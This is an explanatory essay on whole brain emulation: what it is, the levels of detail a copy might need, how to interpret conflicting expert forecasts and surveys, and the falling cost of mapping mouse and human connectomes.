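# How to weigh disagreement among expert forecasters about whole brain emulation

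## What whole brain emulation is, and how a forecast of it is stated

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technology of scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. A successful emulation of a person would have most of their memories and skills and would respond to events much as they would have. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". The standard technical treatment is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop of neuroscientists, microscopists and computing specialists in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the same topics to assess how far the science has progressed since then.

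### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a modern computer run software written for an old one by reproducing, step by step, what the old machine's processor and memory did. It leaves out the electrical details of the old circuits, because the software didn't depend on them.

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain the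 physical trace of the memory, if one existed, and could either recall the event or report that it had no such memory. A better language model would not solve this problem, because the diary holds far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the diarist's brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. The system follows two rules:

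x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also has the same update rule, f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Applied strictly, this standard is too demanding for a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the original and the copy diverge. But brains are noisy, and a person remains recognisably herself despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the errors in the copy be smaller than the noise in the original. The copy may then behave differently from the original, as long as the original could have behaved that way.

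### From living brain to running model

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, in most animals, fires a brief electrical pulse (a spike) when the combined signal is strong enough. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons at 300 in the roundworm *C. elegans*, 130,000 to 140,000 in the brain of an adult fruit fly, about 70 million in a mouse brain and about 86 billion in a human brain. Each count is more than four hundred times the one before it, and the human count is about twelve hundred times the mouse count. Synapses are far more numerous than neurons, with roughly 164 trillion in the human neocortex alone.

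Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three capabilities: recording activity, mapping structure, and modelling.

Researchers record neural activity while the animal is alive. They insert electrodes, or they make neurons produce molecules that glow when the cell is active and film the glow through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how others respond, which shows which neurons affect which. Modellers use some of the recordings to set values that the wiring doesn't determine, such as the strength of a given synapse. They then test the finished model against recordings they didn't use to build it.

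Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians chemically fix the dead tissue to preserve its structure, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people then correct the places where it has split one cell or merged two. The result is a map of the neurons and their connections, called a connectome. Electron microscopes show shape much better than chemistry, so the map has little information on which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels (the pores that carry a neuron's currents) a cell has. Newer methods recover some of this information by swelling the tissue in a gel and labelling its proteins.

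Modelling turns the map and the recordings into equations, one set for each neuron and each synapse. The simplest common version represents a neuron as a running total of its inputs that leaks away over time and triggers a spike when it passes a threshold. More elaborate versions track how ion channels open and close in each part of the cell. The modellers then connect the network to a simulated or robotic body, feed it sights and smells, and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

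The 2008 roadmap instead listed scanning, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. It did not list recording from the living brain, so it relied heavily on translation. Zanichelli and colleagues put recording first, but they expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Under either list, emulating a human brain faces the same obstacle, the structure-to-function problem of working out how neurons behave from a scan of dead tissue.

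According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders of an emulation need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but not a theory of how the brain as a whole produces thought. If the inventory and rules are right, memory and reasoning should appear in the copy even if no one can explain how. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that this is a hypothesis.

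### How much detail to copy

An emulation reproduces causes "at a chosen level of detail", and much of the difficulty lies in choosing that level. The 2008 roadmap sets out eleven levels, from coarsest to finest. From level 4 on, each level generally includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in the abstract, as in classic AI programs |
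| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas, joined on a plan common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
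| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger assemblies |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies lie inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Coarse models need little computing power but a deep understanding of what each brain region computes. Towards the bottom of the table, the physics gets simpler, but the models need enormous amounts of data and computation.

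An emulation can stop short of the last level only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour is insensitive to small-scale detail. Engineers can predict a laser's output without tracking its atoms, and a computer's output without tracking its electrons. Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones, so a model that omits the small eddies goes wrong. If the brain has scale separation at some level, a copy made at that level will behave like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

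Nobody knows where the cut-off is. In an informal poll of experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop, most favoured levels 4 to 6, two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues still lists the question as unresolved, and adds to it the roles of hormones, slow-acting chemical signals and brain cells other than neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a co-author of that report, says there is "no official list" of the components a model must include.

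The level of detail an emulation requires makes a large difference to any forecast of its date. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios of future progress. He did not know the required level, so he drew it at random for each scenario from a distribution centred on electrophysiology. In scenarios that needed more computing power than roughly level 7 requires, emulation was unlikely to arrive at all.

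### What a forecast has to specify

The term "whole brain emulation" could refer to several different achievements, so asking when we will have it has no clear answer until we specify which one. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange them in order. A complete scan of a brain and a database of its parts are milestones on the way. A functional emulation shows activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation has the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people learn, but isn't a copy of anyone. An individual emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills. The further levels are copies that could do the original's job, copies that are conscious, and copies that are the same person as the original. These levels raise philosophical questions that no scan could settle. A forecaster thinking of a species-generic emulation may well name an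 earlier year than one thinking of an individual emulation, even if they agree on all the science.

Someone who had predicted a fruit fly brain emulation by 2026 could claim to have been right, and a critic could deny it, even if they agreed on every fact about the software. The start-up Eon Systems claims to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's published brain model builds on earlier academic work that uses the fly's real connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues list the model's severe simplifications: its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, it omits the direct electrical junctions between cells, and it reduces chemical signalling to excitation and inhibition. After a wave of online demonstrations in which a fly connectome appeared to play video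 games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (September 2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

Once the event is clearly defined, a forecaster can assign it a credence, which is a degree of belief stated as a probability. A full forecast gives a credence that the event will have happened by each future date, such as 2050 or 2075. People usually summarize this with the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

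Many published medians assume that the event will happen eventually. Sandberg's model gives a 50% chance of emulation before 2064 "if it ever arrives", with a 25% chance by 2053 and a 75% chance by 2080. The year 2064 is a conditional median, the date by which emulation has a 50% chance of having arrived, assuming that it ever does. The unconditional probability of arrival by a given date is the conditional probability multiplied by the probability that emulation ever arrives. A forecaster who accepts Sandberg's curve but gives emulation only a 60% chance of ever working would put the probability of arrival by 2064 at 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and by 2080 at 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, so her unconditional median would fall some time after 2080. If she gave it a 40% chance of ever working, she would have no unconditional median, because her probability of arrival would never reach 50%. Two forecasters can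 therefore both quote 2064 and still disagree widely about whether emulation will ever arrive.

### How evidence changes a credence

A prior is the credence a person has in a claim before taking in a given body of evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the credence she should have afterwards. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 (even odds), and a credence of 75% is odds of 3.

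The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule in its usual form is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same equation holds for "not H". Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

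Suppose the claim is that level 4, the spiking network, is enough to emulate a fly, and a researcher starts at even odds. A model built at that level then passes a demanding test. She thinks such a model had a 60% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so her odds rise from 1 to 3, which is a probability of 3/(3+1), or 75%.

She and two colleagues could read the same paper, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still reach different credences. The first colleague might agree with her about the test but have a prior of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 1 to 3, a credence of 25%. The second might share her prior of 50% but doubt the test because he thinks the modellers tuned the network until it was bound to pass. He would consider the result equally probable either way, so his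 likelihood ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 50%.

Forecasts of human emulation differ in much the same way, but more widely. Asimov Press has published the view that a human brain will "likely" run on a computer within the next few decades. Others who know the same connectomes and the same gaps in the models expect it to take a century, or think it will never work. Someone who cannot redo the neuroscience still has to form her own credence.

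## What the forecasters have said, and how far they answer the same question

The main forecasts of human brain emulation come from a mathematical model, a forecasting website and three recent surveys. Sandberg's model has a conditional median of 2064. The website, Metaculus, combines forecasts from volunteers. By October 2025, 173 people had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and 434 had answered a related question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016).

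The surveys went to three different professional groups. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope that later technology can revive them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience.

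| Who | When | Event | Conditional? | Central figure and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2014 | The computing power, scanning and neuroscience needed to emulate a human brain all exist | Yes, on emulation ever arriving | Median 2064; middle half 2053 to 2080 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Aug–Oct 2024 | An emulation of at least one *C. elegans* worm has existed | No; "never" was an option | Median 2045; 10% by 2035, 90% by 2055 |
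| Same survey | Same | The same for a mouse | No | Median 2065; 10% by 2045, 90% by 2095 |
| Same survey | Same | The same for a human | No | Median 2125; 10% by 2075, 90% by 2200 |
| Same survey | Same | Someone could in theory emulate an animal from its preserved brain | Yes, on ideal preservation and ample data from the species | Median 40% |
| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | A human brain has been "successfully emulated in full" | The title states no condition | November 2073; January 2042 to 2207 |
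| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | Emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | The title states no condition | 1% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Apr–June 2025 | Emulation is ever technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025 | Yes, on civilisation and the preserved brains surviving | Mean 62% |
| Caviola and Saad | Feb–Mar 2025 | A brain simulation is the first digital mind | No; "never" was an option | Median 15% |

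Only Sandberg, Metaculus and the neuroscientists give dates for human emulation, and their medians span 61 years. Their ranges aren't directly comparable, because Sandberg's covers only the middle half of his scenarios, while the neuroscientists gave the years by which they were 10% and 90% confident it would be achieved.

### The survey of neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compiled two mailing lists, one of memory specialists and one of neuroscientists more generally. For the specialists, they searched a database of biomedical papers for work on the engram, the physical trace of a memory, and added the people who wrote a book on the subject. For the wider group, they took every email address printed with the abstracts of the 2022 to 2024 meetings of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered specialists $75 and conference attendees $20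 for about twenty minutes' work.

Responses came from 33 of the 273 specialists with working addresses (12.1%) and 279 of the 3,830 conference attendees (7.3%). About three-quarters of the respondents in each group finished the survey, 230 people in all. The emulation questions came in the fifth of six parts, so the number who answered them is probably closer to 230 than to the full 312 who responded.

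Response rates this low could bias the results if people who enjoy speculating about brain emulation were more likely to reply. The invitation reduced that risk by describing the survey only as one on the neuroscience of memory. People could still leave once they saw the questions, but those who left early did not differ significantly from those who finished in age, education, publications or type of research.

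Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. But only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules, and 32.1% disagreed. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what else might be necessary, respondents most often chose a recording of the brain's changing activity.

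Respondents then gave probabilities for three tasks. They were to imagine a laboratory animal's brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at low temperature, and to assume the procedure had gone perfectly.

- **Decoding.** Would the preserved brain hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, in theory? The median answer was 41%.
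- **Emulation without recordings from that animal.** Could someone in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, using a structural map of its brain and recordings from other members of its species? The median was 40%.
- **Emulation with recordings from that animal.** Could someone do so with a complete structural map and detailed recordings from the same animal? The median was 62%.

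Only the decoding question drew answers with two peaks, one near 10% and one near 75%, so the median of 41% describes neither group well. A test for multiple peaks gave a p-value of 0.011, which means that a population with a single peak would rarely produce so clear a split. The emulation question has almost the same median, so it is easy to attribute the split to that question by mistake.

That similarity is odd, because emulating an animal closely enough to reproduce its memories would take far more information than decoding a few of them, so emulation should usually get a lower probability. Some respondents may have thought that the species-wide recordings, which only the emulation question mentioned, compensated for this. Others may not have distinguished the two tasks carefully. In the comments, some respondents called their answers "wild speculation", and some found the term "emulation"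 ambiguous.

In its questions about dates, the survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would have existed. They had to round their answers to a list of options, which were every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". An answer of 2125 could therefore mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

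The late dates are hard to reconcile with the probabilities. The median date by which respondents were 90% sure a human emulation would exist was 2200. But the median chance they gave that emulation was possible even in theory was only 62%, and that was for an animal with a complete map and recordings. Someone who gives 62% can't be 90% sure that a human emulation will exist by 2200, unless she expects builders to have some other kind of data. The medians may reflect different people's answers, but the mismatch suggests that some respondents gave a date assuming emulation would work, even though they could have answered "never".

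Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also found that expertise had no significant effect on the decoding answers. The specialists' median was 30% and the conference attendees' was 50%, but a gap that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.10). With at most 33 specialists, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Respondents' ratings of their own expertise in memory, brain preservation and neural modelling did not correlate significantly with their decoding answers either. On a different question, however, people who rated themselves as more expert in memory gave slightly lower probabilities to emulation without recordings from the same animal.

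The strongest correlation was between respondents' own decoding estimates and what they thought other respondents would say (0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order). Respondents tended to think their colleagues shared their optimism or pessimism, so many probably did not realise how divided their field was.

### How much the question matters

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the same group two versions of a question, and the median chance of emulation rose from 40% to 62% when the question also assumed recordings from the animal itself. To emulate a particular person, such recordings would require studying her brain in detail while she is alive, so they could not be made for someone who has already died. Two forecasts could therefore differ by about twenty percentage points only because one of them leaves out this condition.

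Caviola and Saad found a much larger gap between what respondents thought possible and what they expected to happen first. The median respondent gave an 88% chance that some brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience, compared with 70% for machine learning systems, the kind of AI in wide use today. But when respondents divided 100% among the kinds of system that might be the first digital mind, brain simulations got a median of 15% and machine learning systems got 50%. Someone could therefore call the same respondents enthusiasts or sceptics about brain simulation, depending on the question quoted.

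The 15% is also only the chance that the first digital mind will be a brain simulation, not the chance that emulation will ever arrive. A human emulation built in 2090 would not count if a conscious chatbot had come first, and an emulation of an animal could count. Respondents could also assign probability to no digital mind ever existing, and they gave this an average of 24.5%. The average for brain simulations was 18%, so if a digital mind does arrive, the implied chance that a brain simulation is the first is 18/75.5, or about 24%. The survey's best-known date, a 50% chance by 2050, is for digital minds of any kind, so it is of little use for forecasting emulation.

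The Metaculus figure of 1% is lower partly because it concerns intelligence, not experience. A forecaster could be almost certain that ordinary AI will reach human-level intelligence before emulation does, yet doubt that such an AI would be conscious. On that view, emulation could still produce the first digital mind. The two groups may also disagree about emulation, but comparing 1% with 15% can't show by how much.

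Forecasts also differ over whether the emulation must copy a particular person and whether it must be able to learn. The neuroscientists' definition requires a match to an individual brain. It doesn't mention learning, but an emulation that could not form new memories would soon be easy to tell apart from the original. In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives once researchers have enough computing power, a way to scan a whole brain and a way to turn the scan into a running model. The model does not test whether the result matches the original. The title of the Metaculus question refers to a brain "emulated in full", which could mean a generic human brain or a copy of a specific one. Nobody in these sources was asked to date both a generic and an individual emulation, so we can't tell how many of the 61 years come from this difference.

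The forecasts at the other extreme are of milestones on the way to emulation. Asimov Press describes a path to mapping a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Someone could accept that estimate and still agree with the median neuroscientist that a mouse emulation won't exist until about 2065, because an emulation requires more than a map.

McKenzie and colleagues asked biostasis practitioners a question that combines several of these issues, namely how likely it is that emulation will ever be technically able to revive any people preserved in 2025 or earlier. They asked respondents to assume that technology had advanced as far as necessary, that civilisation had survived and that the preserved brains were still in storage. The mean answer was 62%, but because it depends on these assumptions, it is not a forecast that anyone will actually be revived.

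This 62% and the neuroscientists' 40% are answers to different questions, so the gap does not necessarily mean that practitioners are more optimistic. The practitioners' question was harder in that it concerned real human brains, which often deteriorate before preservation begins, while the neuroscientists imagined an animal's brain preserved perfectly. But it was also easier, since a single successful revival would be enough. Practitioners also disagreed about whether emulation could "revive" someone. 73% at least leaned towards thinking that it could be genuine revival, and 23% leaned the other way. Someone in the second group might give a low probability without doubting the technology.

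McKenzie and colleagues recruited the practitioners through their own professional networks and a biostasis conference, and they acknowledge that people in the field are likely to be optimistic about it. Caviola and Saad similarly warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Andrew McKenzie and Emil Kendziorra worked on both the practitioner survey and the survey of neuroscientists, and Kendziorra is affiliated with the European Biostasis Foundation. These two surveys are therefore less independent than surveys by unrelated teams would be, though that doesn't make either set of answers wrong.

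### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

Whether a forecast is conditional can matter more than any other feature of the question. Sandberg's forecast of 2064 leaves out two ways emulation might never arrive. In 20% of his scenarios, a project can never afford powerful enough computers. His model also assumes that emulation is feasible in principle, meaning that brains are computable and that a scan can capture what matters. He did not include a probability for that assumption because he thought nobody could estimate it.

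A reader who wants an unconditional forecast has to put both back in:

P(emulation by year t) = P(feasible in principle) × P(hardware is ever good enough) × P(by year t, if it arrives).

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that emulation is feasible in principle. Her probability of emulation by 2064 is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%. Her probability that it ever arrives is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so she has no unconditional median date. The calculation in the previous section gave 30% by 2064 because the 60% there already accounted for the chance that computers would fall short.

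She has an unconditional median only if she gives feasibility a probability above 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 is exactly 50%. At 83%, her median would be about 2080. If she were certain that emulation is feasible, it would fall between 2064 and 2080. The neuroscientists' answers suggest which figures are plausible. With their 62% for emulation with recordings, the chance of emulation ever arriving would be 49.6%, just too low for a median. With their 40% for emulation without recordings, it would be 32%.

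Sandberg also ran the model with different data on computing power, and with a different curve fitted to the original data. The table uses the same 60% for each version.

| Computing forecast | Scenarios with good enough hardware | Conditional median | Chance by that year | Chance of ever arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version: growth that levels off | 80% | 2064 | 24% | 48% |
| Older data, also levelling off | 49% | 2059 | 15% | 29% |
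| Slower growth that never levels off | 100%, eventually | 2115 | 30% | 60% |

The version with the earliest conditional median, 2059, gives emulation the lowest chance of ever arriving. If growth in computing levels off early, emulation succeeds only in scenarios where it needs relatively little computing power, and these tend to succeed soon. The version with the latest conditional median, 2115, is the only one that gives this reader an unconditional median, which falls some time after 2129. Someone who compared only the three conditional medians would mistake the second version for the most optimistic and the third for the least.

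Sandberg warns readers not to rely too heavily on any of these numbers. He describes the inputs as largely "the author's own guesses" and says the 20% is not a serious bound on the chance of emulation.

Quoting the main result without its condition, as a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, also overstates the probability, even for someone who is certain that emulation is feasible in principle. In Sandberg's main version, that person should give 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

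Once the forecasts are in the same form, it is less obvious who is more optimistic. The reader who gives feasibility 60% expects emulation sooner, if it comes, than the median neuroscientist does, but is more doubtful that it will ever come. She gives emulation a 24% chance by 2064 and a 36% chance by 2080, while the median neuroscientist gives it only 10% by 2075. Later the median neuroscientist becomes the more confident of the two, reaching 50% in 2125 and 90% in 2200, while the reader can never go above 48%.

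If the Metaculus forecast is unconditional, its users give emulation about an even chance by the end of 2073, while the median neuroscientist gives it about 10% by then. A less demanding definition of emulation on Metaculus might explain part of the gap. If both mean the same event, the neuroscientist would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about nine to move from odds of 1:9 to the even odds on Metaculus.

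## The case that a human brain will be emulated within decades

Forecasters who expect a human brain emulation within decades generally argue that engineers can copy a brain part by part without understanding how the whole produces thought, and that mapping the wiring, the most expensive step, is quickly becoming affordable. The economist Robin Hanson made the argument about copying in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and Sandberg and Bostrom developed it in their 2008 roadmap. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth relies on it when he urges people to have their brains preserved. The argument about cost is newer. Max Schons, a physician who led the project behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, makes it in his 2026 essay for Asimov Press.

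Agreement among these people is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Hanson and Hayworth both attended the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Schons thanks Sandberg and Hayworth in his acknowledgements.

### Copying without understanding

Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of computer. In an interview with the journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he described two ways to port a program. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that works the same way. Or she can write an emulator of the old computer and run the program on it unchanged, which requires her to understand the computer but not the program.

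In a brain, the cells and synapses correspond to the old computer, and the person's memories and skills to the program. Hanson's argument then runs as follows:

1. A brain consists of small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has a limited range of internal states and interacts with the others in a limited number of ways.
2. For each type of unit, scientists can find a model that predicts well enough how its state changes in response to its inputs.
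3. They can take a particular brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections.
4. A computer that runs all these models together, connected as in the original, will respond to the same inputs with the same general behaviour, even if some details differ.

Hanson told Horgan that three technologies would be enough to emulate a human brain: brain scans with sufficient spatial and chemical detail, a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals, and cheap computers.

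The second step is the most doubtful. Hanson argues that ordinary physics and chemistry are local, so a cell can respond only to what reaches it, and that brain states survive small disturbances, so a model can be slightly wrong without ruining the result. He concludes that a good enough model should exist, "though it may be hard to find". He also told Horgan that engineers have already built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. This is only modest support for his argument, because an engineer who builds an artificial hand knows what a hand does and can see whether hers works. Hanson expects the builders of an emulation to work without that kind of knowledge.

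Sandberg and Bostrom, whose roadmap rests on the same idea, give an example. Suppose the brain joins the separate features of a concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons and their connections, an accurate model of those properties will produce it too, even if the model's builders didn't know the rhythm mattered.

Sandberg and Bostrom think the builders of an emulation would still need some knowledge of the brain. Someone has to decide which features of the tissue to record and know what normal brain activity looks like in order to test the copy. They list three further assumptions: scientists can understand the parts well enough to model them at the chosen level of detail, engineers can build a computer that runs the model, and the model needs to include only the brain and some of the body. Critics most often deny that scientists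 can learn enough about the parts from a scan.

The argument, if sound, shows only that emulation is possible. To estimate a date, a forecaster must also consider trends in technology. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such a forecast was feasible because emulation has a well-defined goal, which researchers could apparently reach by extending existing technology. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much scanners and computers need to improve, and how long that would take at various rates of progress.

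Hanson's own date is later than "within decades" usually implies. He told Horgan that the three technologies would probably be good enough "within roughly a century". In a later blog post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he gave an "unconditional 80% chance" that his book about an economy run by emulations would prove a useful guide, up from at least 5% in the book. Taken literally, this implies at least an 80% chance that emulations will arrive eventually, but the post doesn't give a date. He also offered a bet, but it would begin only once emulations were as cheap as the median human worker, so it would never be settled if emulations never arrived.

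Hayworth's argument depends even less on a date, because a well-preserved brain can be stored until emulation is possible. In his essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, people a century from now ask why their grandparents chose not to preserve the circuitry of their brains, though they could have and knew that scanning and simulation were "around the corner". He writes that the best science of the time identified this circuitry "unequivocally" as the seat of memory, skill and personality. In a later survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, most of the neuroscientists agreed with him about where memories are stored, but the median estimate of the chance of emulation from a preserved brain, without recordings from the same animal, was below 50%.

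### The prospects by 2063

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered whether emulation could plausibly arrive by 2063. They identified four technologies it would require: a brain scanner, a method for turning scans into a model, a computer powerful enough to run the model, and a simulated body and environment. Hanson had given a reason for the last in 1994, warning that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad.

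Eth and his co-authors were most uncertain about whether engineers would develop tiny probes that could collect data from neurons throughout a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They constructed four scenarios from these two factors. In the one they judged most likely, emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

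That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely of four scenarios may have a probability only a little above 25%. The total chance of emulation would be higher if other scenarios also included it. The year 2063 was the end of the fifty-year period chosen for the study, so its closeness to Sandberg's conditional median of 2064 is not independent support for that estimate.

Probes that could record every neuron in a brain are still a long way off. According to Schons, the best optical methods record about a million neurons some 20 times a second. He takes 200 times a second as the goal. At that rate, recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would produce 700 times as much data as the best current methods do, and recording a human brain would produce about 860,000 times as much. The recent progress he finds most encouraging has come from mapping dead tissue.

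### The cost of mapping a mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. As Schons summarises it, 20 electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, which would cost $200 million to $300 million and produce about 500 petabytes of images. Human proofreading, which corrects the software's mistakes in tracing neurons, would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

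Proofreading therefore accounts for more than 95% of the cost. A proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. Schons recalls that in 2023 he found brain emulation "absurd" because of this projection. He now thinks a project could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated tracing.

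Expansion microscopy makes small structures visible by enlarging the tissue itself. Technicians infuse the tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The polymer then swells and expands the tissue. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue expands to twenty times its original width, a structure 10 nanometres wide becomes 200 nanometres wide and can be seen. Light microscopes can also show colour, so technicians can stain particular proteins and see which receptors a synapse has.

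E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, colours neurons to make them easier to tell apart. Its method gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, called a barcode, which researchers then stain with coloured antibodies. Tracing software can follow a coloured neuron from image to image much more easily than one grey neuron among thousands. If a neuron can either have or lack each of n proteins, there are 2ⁿ possible barcodes, so twenty proteins would allow about a million.

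PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, works on greyscale images instead. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neuron reconstructions that people had checked, to teach it the usual branching patterns, curves and proportions of real cells. When the software proposes joining two fragments into one neuron, the network scores how realistic the combined cell would look, and the software rejects implausible joins. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, so that a person can check some 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would still take about 7.4 million hours.

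Barcodes and PATHFINDER both reduce the need for proofreading, so their savings don't simply multiply. But Schons's forecast may come true even if only one of them succeeds.

An 80-fold reduction in proofreading costs would not bring the total down to $100 million unless imaging also became much cheaper. It would cut Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $88 million and $263 million, and adding Wellcome's imaging costs gives a total of roughly $290 million to $560 million. Later in the same essay, Schons gives a similar figure, putting a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions".

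Wellcome's proofreading estimate may also be too low a starting point. Schons says that proofreading a rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000, which comes to $70 billion for a mouse brain, more than three times Wellcome's upper figure. An 80-fold reduction would still leave a cost of $875 million. The $100 million target is therefore plausible only if software takes over almost all the proofreading. Schons assumes it will, and he says many experts expect this in the near term.

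Past progress gives some reason for optimism, but not for expecting costs to fall that fast. The cost of mapping a connectome fell 165-fold in roughly four decades, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 per neuron for recent maps of small animals such as fruit flies. A $100 million mouse map would cost about $1.40 per neuron, 700 times less than the current cost of proofreading alone. The US National Institutes of Health has a slower schedule. Its programme, launched in 2023, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

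### Two estimates for scanning a human brain

Schons estimates the cost of a human connectome by scaling up the cost of a mouse connectome. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so he multiplies the cost by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first map. Later maps would cost tens of billions each, since the project would already own the microscopes. He assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading but that microscopes and storage cost what they do now.

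A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, relies mainly on the same report by Zanichelli and colleagues but arrives at a figure of about $4 billion. It bases this figure on rough calculations of how many microscopes a scan would need and for how long. The calculations made extensive use of the AI model Claude.

The memo's estimate for electron microscopes is as high as Schons's. It assumes that scanning a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take some 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

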